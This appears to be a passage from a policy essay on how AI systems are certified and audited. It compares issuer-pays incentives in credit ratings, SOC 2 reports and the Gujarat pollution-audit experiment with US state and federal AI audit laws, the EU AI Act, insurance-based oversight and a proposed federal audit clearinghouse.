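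None of these steps is a finding of fraud against Delve or its auditors. The AICPA responded with general guidance that didn't name Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes the May guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. Under the guidance, SOC 2 engagements don't meet professional standards if they have identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests because the firm didn't tailor them to each client's risks. If the allegations are true, the reports would not meet those standards.

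The AICPA's guidance warns that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. A copied report can look fine until a reviewer compares it with another. When reviewers see warning signs, the AICPA suggests comparing several reports, often about five, from different partners at the firm. If a firm copied half its reports, a random sample of five would include at least two copies 81 percent of the time. From June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of such reviews early and help them choose which files to read.

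A new firm's first peer review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols, according to the security vendor Lema, and customers may take enrolment itself as a sign of quality. A firm that signed one report every working day could issue nearly 400 before its first review.

In August the AICPA was considering how private-equity ownership and technology affect auditors' independence (Cohn 2026, *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*). By October it had partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company on a certificate for the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*), so the body that sets the rules for SOC 2 will also help shape AI certification.

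### Which predictions held?

The best-supported prediction is that certifiers inflate their assessments when the party being certified pays them. Evidence for this comes from bonds and factory audits, and the CDO studies show the same agency judging more generously where its incentives differed. The bond evidence also fits the more specific prediction that inflation grows with the fee. But Bonsall's result shows that payment by the issuer can improve information at the same time. Bolton and colleagues' model leaves this out because it treats the quality of the agency's signal as fixed.

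The effect of competition seems to depend on what customers want and whether anyone checks the certificates. Drivers want a pass and care little about its accuracy, and competition among garages is associated with leniency. Bond issuers also want high ratings, but some investors check them and may refuse to pay for a rating they distrust, so the disagreement over Fitch is less surprising. Lizzeri's more hopeful prediction requires buyers who notice when a certificate is uninformative. The CDO investors apparently didn't notice, and neither did the companies that filed SOC 2 reports without reading them.

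If the allegations against Delve are true, the affair fits three of the models. Giving every client a near-identical pass resembles the uninformative certificate in Lizzeri's model, though Lizzeri's certifier is open about its rule and has no rivals. Customers who require a report without reading it make the label valuable regardless of the information it carries, as regulation does in Opp and colleagues' model. In Strausz's model, an auditor willing to work for less than $2,000 would be hard to trust because it has little future income to lose. Delve's reputation did suffer once the allegations were public, but they came out because somebody shared a spreadsheet by mistake.

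These settings resemble AI certification to different degrees.

| Setting | Similar to AI certification | Different from AI certification |
|---|---|---|
| CDO ratings | Complex products, large repeat clients, and judgement added to a model's output | Defaults eventually reveal many bad ratings |
| Corporate bond ratings | The client holds information that outsiders need | Agencies have long records of defaults to learn from |
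| Emissions tests | Other people bear much of the harm from a false pass | The test is standard, and thousands of garages offer it |
| Factory audits | Results depend on access and on the inspector's skill | Buyers can often send their own inspectors |
| SOC 2 reports | Software companies buy them, and many receivers only check that they exist | Most of Delve's clients were small, and there were hundreds of them |

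CDO ratings are probably the closest match for audits of the largest AI developers, where a few clients account for most of the work and the certifier has to use judgement. SOC 2 is closer to the market for ordinary AI products such as the hospital's diagnostic model. A hospital's software could check an attested certificate in milliseconds, but it would accept a certificate based on a copied audit if the certifier had put the right hash on the list.

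## Who certifies AI developers, and who pays?

Most of the audit arrangements that American politicians and companies set up in 2026 let the AI developer choose and pay its auditor, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. The arrangements differ in how they define independence, how much of the result they make public, and whether the state decides who may audit. Nearly all concern frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, so they would not cover the hospital's diagnostic software.

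### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives all their reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

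The accord set no dates, but the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports that by that date each company will also form its internal monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. The deadline for hiring an auditor is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor would presumably test against. There is no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company can meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

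The accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor. Avani Desai, who runs the security assessment firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, explain what they excluded, and submit their own work to independent review.

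Schellman sells such audits, as Desai's article discloses. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, also asks for rules, partly because they would protect careful auditors from cheaper and less careful rivals. Both writers would gain from standards that their competitors can't meet. Their argument may still be right, since the allegations against Delve describe the kind of cheap audit they want to exclude. But some requirements improve audits and others mostly keep new firms out, and legislators shouldn't let established auditors decide which are which. Desai does concede that very expensive audits would shut out smaller developers.

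NVIDIA is an unusual signatory because it also makes the chips that attest other companies' models and owns shares in two other signatories. The accord's controls cover how a company trains and deploys models, so an auditor could finish reviewing NVIDIA without checking how it guards its signing keys or rates its firmware.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than the accord by making audits compulsory under the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the audit requirement a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The act otherwise mostly follows those two states' template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first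 qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

Under the text passed by the Illinois General Assembly, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. Neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. No public body licenses auditors or lists acceptable ones.

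The ban on payment by results removes the fee for passes that drives ratings inflation in Bolton and colleagues' model, but the auditor still wants to be hired again. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million on each annual audit and normally has a 10 percent chance of losing the client each year. An auditor that keeps the client for next year can then expect to do ten more audits. If a harsh report raises this year's chance of dismissal from 10 to 40 percent, it costs the auditor an average of $3 million in future profit. The contract would still satisfy the act, because the fee for this year's work is the same whatever the report contains. The rule on financial interests doesn't plainly cover other work for the same client or free computing credits, such as those OpenAI gave METR's investigators.

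Auditors in Illinois will have a right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may require them to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits make sense for material that a rival or a foreign government would like to steal. They also make a disputed finding harder to defend and would make it hard for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

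The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the act, explain any material deviation, and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the audit's methods, name the people who worked on the audit, and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days.

However, the developer decides what to redact from that copy. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns permit. The state also receives the redacted copy, so in most cases only the developer and the auditor it hired will see the full report.

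Anthropic has proposed a stronger rule. Its framework for regulating advanced AI, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis *SB 813* (2026), would have the evaluator publish its own review of the developer's risk report, including a judgement on whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise generally be free to criticise the developer's conduct. This would give outsiders some protection against a developer that hides bad news by calling it a trade secret.

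An unfavourable audit in Illinois doesn't block a model. Under the act, only the state's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own safety framework, misleading the public about it or skipping the audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An auditor that wrongly gives a developer a clean report faces no penalty under the act and has no licence that could be revoked.

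The Illinois act leaves duties and remedies under other laws unchanged, so a clean audit report doesn't protect a developer from lawsuits. This is a strength of the act, because developers have to pay for their audits and so have reason to look for a cheap and lenient auditor.

### California's registered auditors

California has begun by deciding who may act as an AI auditor, before requiring developers to hire one. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*).

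SB 813 creates a higher category, the independent verification organisation, which is a private body that the state has designated as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing methods to assess them. According to the official summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating these verifiers, and must first consult working groups of interested parties. Each verifier must later send an annual report to the agency and the legislature. The summary doesn't mention any duty for developers to hire a verifier.

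The legal value of a certificate changed while the bill was before the legislature. The March 2025 version would have given civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Another version would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, leaving injured people to prove otherwise. The official summary of the final act mentions neither benefit. Without one, there is less reason to expect developers to buy certificates for legal protection regardless of the information they carry, which is the danger in Opp and colleagues' model.

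The version that the Assembly committee analysed in July 2026 had two standards, a minimum one for compliance with state law and an advanced one for systems that went substantially further. Receivers would have learned more from these than from a single pass mark. That version would also have let the state suspend or remove auditors for reasons including false statements in their reports, conflicts of interest and poor records. A new seven-member commission, with two seats for companies that develop or use AI, would have written the standards. The final act assigns that task to the Government Operations Agency instead, so companies lose their reserved seats, though they may gain similar influence through the working groups.

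### Congress, Brussels and the accountants

The FRONTIER Act would require independent AI audits across the United States. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026, with stricter requirements for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). They took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). OpenAI supports the audit requirement (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026).

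The bill is still a long way from becoming law. By 17 September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

Its sponsors want uniform national rules to replace differing state ones. Illinois already lets developers comply with a federal law instead of its own, provided that the federal law requires audits and incident reports that are at least roughly as demanding. A single national audit would save developers money and make them easier to compare. But if the national standard were weak and replaced the state ones, there would be no stricter audit left to reveal its weaknesses.

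The European Union's AI Act is the main exception to issuer-pays. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI providers, can alert the Commission to a model that may pose serious risks. If an evaluation finds problems, the Commission can require changes, restrict the model or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

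An evaluator that the Commission appoints doesn't depend on the developer for future work. But the Commission evaluates a model when it lacks the information to judge compliance or suspects a serious risk. Many models may therefore never be evaluated, and a doctor can't take the lack of an evaluation as evidence that a model is compliant or safe.

Companies can also buy a certificate that no law requires. The AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) jointly offer a SOC 2 examination paired with a certificate called AIUC-1. Desai describes AIUC-1 as technical testing of AI agents, repeated every quarter as risks change. Quarterly tests are a clear improvement on an annual visit, but the client still hires the auditor, and the AIUC-1 tests can't make the SOC 2 report reliable if the accountant signs it without looking at the evidence.

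| | White House accord | Illinois | California | EU AI Act | AICPA and AIUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the certifier? | The company | The developer | No rule in SB 813's summary | The Commission | The company |
| Who pays? | The company | The developer | No rule in SB 813's summary | The Commission | The company |
| Who licenses the certifier? | Nobody | Nobody, though the act sets conditions | A state agency designates verifiers, and a registry lists auditors | The Commission selects the experts | The AICPA sets the rules for SOC 2 |
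| What does a pass bring? | No legal benefit | Compliance with the audit duty, but no shield from lawsuits | No legal benefit in SB 813's summary | No certificate | A certificate to show customers |
| Who sees the result? | A committee of the company's board | The public and the state, after redaction | The agency and legislature get annual reports from verifiers | The Commission, with no routine publication | Customers who ask for it |
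| What follows a bad result? | The board committee should see that the company fixes the problem | The attorney general can sue over violations | No penalty for developers in SB 813's summary | Orders to change, restrict or withdraw the model, and fines | Customers may go elsewhere |

### Should the state license private verifiers?

SB 813 grew out of an idea called regulatory markets. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has argued that governments should set the results they want from AI companies and require those companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version, in which developers who opt in get some protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations, sponsored SB 813, which AI safety groups supported and technology trade associations opposed.

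Supporters think private verifiers would have more expertise than a government department, since they can hire engineers at market salaries. Supporters also expect private verifiers to be faster. Jerry McNerney, the senator who wrote SB 813, wanted standards from independent experts who could "nimbly adapt to evolving technology", which a legislature can hardly do when models change every few months. Verifiers who compete for clients also have a reason to find cheaper and better tests. Under Hadfield's proposal, competing by being lenient would be risky, because the government would withdraw the licence of any verifier whose clients did badly.

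Critics reply that a developer would still be hiring its own verifier. New York's emissions-testing garages passed more cars where they had more competitors, and an AI verifier would have far fewer clients than a garage, so it would depend more on each one. The protection from lawsuits that Ball proposes would also appeal most to the developers with the most to hide.

The disagreement depends largely on whether the government can tell from results that a verifier is lenient. For catastrophic risks, it mostly can't. Suppose a verifier oversees five developers, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious incident per year if the verifier is strict and a 3 percent chance if it is lenient. Over ten years, a lenient verifier has a 22 percent chance of seeing no incidents, while a strict one has a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one. A regulator that withdrew a verifier's licence after the first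 incident would often punish a strict verifier.

Hadfield's scheme suits hospital software much better. Suppose the models approved by one verifier miss 6 percent of tumours and those approved by another miss 3 percent. Over 1,000 confirmed tumours each, the first group would miss about 60 and the second about 30. A regulator could see that difference within a year or two and act on it, if hospitals report the tumours their software missed. Licensed private verifiers are therefore more promising for ordinary AI products than for the frontier models that started the debate.

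Expertise isn't a simple argument for private firms either, because nobody yet knows how to do parts of the job well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment could reduce the conflicts of interest in purely internal reviews. But it also says it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Competition may help verifiers improve these evaluations, but it also leaves plenty of room for a lenient verifier to choose a weak test and defend it as a reasonable scientific judgement.

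Anthropic has moved towards supporting compulsory testing. In 2024 it wanted government and industry to experiment with third-party testing before fixing the rules. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was comparing frontier models to aircraft and proposing that governments block the release of models that fail safety tests. A qualified third party would test them for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If governments could block releases, the stakes of each verdict would be much higher than in Illinois. The public would benefit more from a careful audit, but developers would also have more to gain from a false pass.

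### How much an audit lets anyone conclude

An independent auditor who spends three days with a model and one who works inside the company all year may both sign a clean report. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by the institute AVERI and its co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference visible. The levels grade the audit, not the AI system, so a dangerous model could have a higher-level audit than a safe one.

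A level 1 audit examines a system for a limited time and resembles the outside tests that leading developers already allow. It supports the modest conclusion that the auditor found no serious problem in what it saw. Levels 2 and 3 give the auditor deeper access, so its conclusions depend less and less on what the developer says about itself. Level 4 is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. At that level, an auditor could assure one country that a developer in a rival country was complying with a treaty.

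Attestation adds little at level 1, where the auditor largely trusts the developer to supply the right model, but it becomes important at the upper levels. An auditor who suspects deception has to know that the model tested is the one serving the public, and that the developer didn't replace it after testing. A signed measurement of the running software can establish this, unlike interviews and documents. The audit then also depends on the chip vendor, so a level 4 audit that relied on NVIDIA's attestations would need a way to address the possibility that NVIDIA had signed something false.

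The levels would also make the laws easier to compare. The Illinois act requires an annual audit with broad access to documents, but leaves the depth of testing largely to auditing standards and best practice. The accord doesn't specify a level, so a developer could satisfy it with a level 1 audit and accurately describe the result to customers as independent verification, though that description would not be very informative.

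### Who approves the measurement?

None of these arrangements puts the measurement of a specific piece of software on an approved list, as attestation requires.

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act, including the duty to publish and follow a safety framework, and can do this without recording which software was running. The act's transparency reports must give a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but they don't have to include a hash of its weights. Under California's July version, standards would have been written for categories and types of AI system, with a notice that the state didn't endorse any particular system. The European Commission can examine a particular model, but the AI Act doesn't require it to publish fingerprints of the models it found acceptable. The accord's auditors assess a company's controls.

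The laws and attestation also differ in what counts as a change to a model. Illinois requires a new transparency report when a developer releases a new or "substantially modified" model, and the developer describes in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. An attested measurement changes if even one byte of the software does. A developer that updates its service every week produces 52 measurements a year. An annual audit that tested the running software would cover one of them, and quarterly retests like those for AIUC-1 would cover four, leaving 48 untested.

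The medical regulator in the hospital example is in a better position, because it could publish the hash of version 3.2 when it clears that version. For frontier models, the auditor could add the hashes of the weights, the surrounding software and the settings to its signed report. Illinois already makes large developers publish parts of their transparency reports in a machine-readable form to help others verify claims about models, so the format would not be a major obstacle.

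Keeping the list current would be harder. An auditor could run a fixed set of tests on every small update inside attested hardware, as Schnabl and colleagues propose, and examine only the larger changes by hand. This would cost more than an annual visit, and the auditor would have to decide which changes were small. It would be cheaper to let the developer sign its own updates between audits, but with weekly updates and annual audits, the doctor would depend on the developer's own approval for 51 weeks of the year.

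## Which rules make certifiers more honest?

The strongest evidence that new rules can make certifiers more honest comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors, as most AI developers do. The experiment stopped about half of a group of these factories from doing either and left the rest as they were.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

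Gujarat's audit system looked strict. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) explain in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that since 1996 heavily polluting factories had to hire an auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and an audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. A factory that filed no report risked closure.

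Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that should have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Auditors and factory owners told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements. According to J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, nobody verified their reports.

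The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years, starting in 2009. The rules stayed the same for 240 of them. The researchers assigned the other 233 an auditor at random, and a central pool paid that auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineering colleges that never audited these factories repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

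Near the end, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old rules. They found 59 percent of readings for particles in the air above the legal limit, compared with the 7 percent the ordinary auditors had reported. The auditors had placed 73 percent of readings just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention.

Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limits, and the new rules cut that share by about 80 percent. These figures imply that roughly 65 percent of the readings over the limit passed under the old rules and 14 percent under the new ones. In the running example, the doctor should ignore a pass from a certifier with a false-pass rate of 65 percent. At 14 percent, a pass would mean a 75 percent chance that the pipeline is sound.

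Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the factories covered by the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

The factories with more honest auditors also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which threatened or ordered closure in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where it was just above the limit. An AI audit law that attaches no serious consequence to a bad report is unlikely to produce even this much improvement.

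### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from each change, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. There were too few factories to test the changes separately.

Reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonuses began, even though these factories were getting cleaner. That suggests the bonuses helped, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at ordinary factories after a surprise check there. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the greater accuracy, since audit firms working under both sets of rules had the extra money in either case.

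The changes probably also depended on one another. Without surprise checks, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. If factories could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would keep winning clients despite the checks. An auditor paid 24,000 rupees couldn't have afforded to take all the measurements, even if assigned at random. A government that copies only the cheapest part of the package may therefore get very little of the benefit.

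The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. Around three in ten factories filed no report each year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the old rules these included some of the dirtiest. They tentatively estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

### Changing how certifiers earn their money

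The simplest reform is to make clients pay the fee whatever the verdict. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required payment upfront. This removes the immediate reward for a good rating but, as under the Illinois act, the client can still hire someone else next time. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. A flat fee also has to be high enough to pay for the work, and in Lizzeri's market it makes coarse verdicts more profitable than exact ones.

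Another option is for readers to pay. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary, the ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Xia (2014) later found that Standard & Poor's ratings became more informative about a company after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began to cover it. An investor-paid agency may therefore also help people who don't buy its ratings, by making its rivals' mistakes easier to see. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised trial.

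The main objection to reader payment is free-riding. Suppose 1,000 clinics send patients to hospitals that use the diagnostic model. A thorough audit would cost $1 million and be worth $5,000 to each clinic, or $5 million in total, but no clinic would pay for it alone, and each would rather wait for the others to pay. A list of approved hashes is also easy to copy once one subscriber has it. A compulsory levy would solve this problem, but somebody would then have to decide which auditors get the money.

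Readers don't always want strictness either. A bank that may hold less capital against highly rated bonds benefits from generous ratings too.

### Disclosing attempts and repeating audits

To stop operators from shopping for a favourable verdict, a rule could require them to name every certifier they approached and publish what each one found. In the earlier shopping example, sound pipelines always pass, so a single disclosed fail would show that a pipeline is unsound. Medical journals apply a similar rule when they require trials to be registered.

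This remedy has had less direct testing than the Gujarat reforms, and operators could get around it. If the test is public, an operator can run it privately and approach a certifier only when it is sure of passing. Voluntary disclosure also puts whoever does it at a disadvantage. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) observe in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that a company which documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a rival that says little avoids this exposure. The rule would therefore have to bind every operator.

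Random second audits target certifiers that lie. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, model a company with a cheap internal auditor, who may collude with the manager, and an honest but more expensive external one. Occasional external audits can deter collusion if the penalty is large enough. In a simple version, a certifier refuses a bribe *b* when

*r* × *d* × *L* ≥ *b*

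Here *r* is the chance of a second audit, *d* is the chance that it exposes a lie, and *L* is what the certifier loses if caught. If the bribe is 4 and *r* is 20 percent, as in Gujarat, *L* has to be at least 20 even if second audits always expose lies, and at least 40 if they expose them only half the time.

Second audits are less effective when certifiers have few clients. A Gujarat audit team could inspect up to 15 factories a year. If each audit had a 20 percent chance of being repeated, a team that falsified all 15 reports would have less than a 4 percent chance of avoiding a second audit. An AI auditor that falsified reports for its only three clients would have a 51 percent chance. The authorities would have to repeat two-thirds of the AI auditor's audits to bring its chance down to the Gujarat team's.

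### Making careless certifiers pay

Victims could also sue a certifier that carelessly passed an unsound pipeline. In a 2024 report, NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, suggested that how well independent AI evaluation works may depend partly on auditors' exposure to liability, but it called for more study.

A certifier can't pay more in damages than it owns. Suppose an auditor's false pass has a 2 percent chance of causing $500 million of harm for which a court holds it liable. The expected harm is $10 million, but an auditor with $5 million in assets expects to lose only $100,000. If a harsh report would cost it $3 million in future business, as in the earlier Illinois example, the threat of a lawsuit won't make it honest.

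Victims would also have to prove that the careless audit caused their loss, which would be hard for the contractors suing Delve. Auditors who fear lawsuits may turn down risky clients or fill their reports with disclaimers, but the doctor needs clear information about those clients in particular.

### The case for insurers

Insurers have more capital than auditors and lose money when they underestimate a risk. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* therefore proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to private verifiers that developers choose and pay.

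The earlier liability example shows why this could work. A sound pipeline leads to average damages of 1 a year, an unsound one leads to 10, and 30 percent of pipelines are sound. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge 7.3 to break even. A competitor with a good test could profitably cover the sound ones for 2. It would lose an average of 8 a year on each unsound pipeline it mistook for a sound one, so it has reason to make the test accurate. The auditors in Bolton and colleagues' model, in contrast, earn more by passing both kinds.

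Insurers have shaped safety standards before. Fire insurers founded the body that drafts many American fire codes, and car insurers funded an institute whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades, according to the CSIS think-tank paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). An insurer may also pay for safety measures that no single client would. LawAI compares such an insurer to a company that insures most of a neighbourhood and so gains more from shared protection than any one household does. An insurer of several AI developers could likewise pay for research that helps them all.

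But people with insurance can become careless, because the insurer will pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects cases in which insurance reduced harm overall and others in which it did not.

### Why insurers are withdrawing

The most immediate objection is that many insurers don't want the business. More than 60 American property and liability insurers filed to exclude AI from their policies in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests, CSIS reports. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley are among the insurers that have asked to limit their liability, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. A few insurers do sell AI cover. Munich Re, for example, insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. But these specialist policies pay at most $25 million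 to $50 million per client.

Rare disasters are hard to price because past experience provides so little evidence of how likely they are. The fair annual premium for full cover against a $10 billion disaster is $100 million if the annual chance is 1 in 100, but $10 million if it is 1 in 1,000. Ten years without a disaster would be 90 percent likely in the first case and 99 percent likely in the second, so such a record would barely help the insurer tell which premium is right.

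Losses from AI may also come all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, they will average $10 million a year, and reserves of $20 million will be enough in more than 99 years out of 100. If all the hospitals use the same model and one fault affects them all, the average is still $10 million a year, but on average 99 years out of 100 have no claims and one has claims of $1 billion. CSIS compares this pattern to terrorism and pandemics, which insurers can't handle by spreading risk across many clients.

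The low limits on AI policies also weaken the argument that insurers have their own capital at stake. Suppose a $1 million inspection would halve a 1 percent annual chance of a $10 billion disaster. The inspection would prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million would save only $250,000, so it wouldn't pay for the inspection.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a public backstop for losses too large for private insurers, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents. This could persuade insurers to return, but it wouldn't by itself make them more careful about catastrophes. If taxpayers cover everything above $50 million, the insurer still saves only $250,000 by inspecting. The nuclear scheme partly addresses this by making reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at anyone's reactor. AI developers in a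 similar scheme would have a reason to want honest audits of their rivals.

Financial markets could also supply the capital. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster happens. Each developer would pay interest at a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on an independent safety index, which the article likens to a credit rating. This brings back the original problem, because developers would save money by influencing whoever compiles the index.

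Ordinary insurance needs evaluators too. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* says that without independent evaluation of models, insurers price uncertainty instead of risk. CSIS recommends licensing independent verifiers to work alongside insurance, whereas LawAI wants insurance to replace them. The disagreement is mainly about who should hire the evaluator. An insurer has more reason than a developer to hire an honest one, because the insurer will pay for mistakes while the developer wants a pass.

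Insurers already have some influence on AI auditing. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company among the funders of AVERI, the institute behind *Frontier AI Auditing*. The company also insures AI risks and helps issue the AIUC-1 certificate. If it insures the companies that hold the certificate, a lax test would cost it money.

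Insurance suits the hospital's diagnostic model much better than it suits frontier AI. Missed tumours are common enough to count, and a single claim is small enough to pay. Attestation would also help with what CSIS identifies as the most fundamental obstacle, which is that insurers cannot see which models their clients run. A policy could cover only reports from version 3.2 and require a signed measurement with each claim. The insurer would still have to limit how many hospitals using the same model it covers.

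### A clearinghouse for AI audits

The AI proposal closest to the Gujarat reforms is *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026), a memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank. Under their proposal, a federal body would accredit AI auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits. Fees from participating companies would fund the system.

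| Feature | Ordinary Gujarat audits | Reformed Gujarat audits | Proposed AI clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | A lottery | The clearinghouse, as a neutral intermediary |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central pool | Companies, through an opt-in industry fee |
| How high is the fee? | Often too low for a proper audit | Fixed, and high enough for one | Funding should sustain new auditors |
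| Who may audit? | Teams with the regulator's certificate | The same teams | Auditors with formal accreditation |
| Does anyone repeat the audit? | No | Yes, for 20 percent of readings | Not among the four main recommendations |
| Do auditors earn more for accuracy? | No | Yes, in the second year | Not among the four main recommendations |
| Can companies stay out? | Not legally | Not legally | They can decline the fee |

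The clearinghouse would adopt the two changes that stop auditors from depending on their clients. Surprise checks and accuracy bonuses are just as important, because an assigned auditor can still take a bribe or skip the work. Congress could require these checks and bonuses from the start, and they would cost little compared with the audits.

The opt-in fee is the weakest part. Developers with the most to hide can decline to join, and a few large members would probably supply most of the money and could threaten to leave. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813, supports voluntary verification for ordinary harms to people and property, but argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that participation can't be optional where the harm could be catastrophic. A compulsory fee would fit frontier developers better.

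A federal body could also come under political pressure. Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, a nominally independent division, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If a clearinghouse had discretion to choose each developer's auditor, it could assign lenient auditors to a president's friends. A public lottery among accredited auditors would make this much harder, though officials could still decide whom to accredit.

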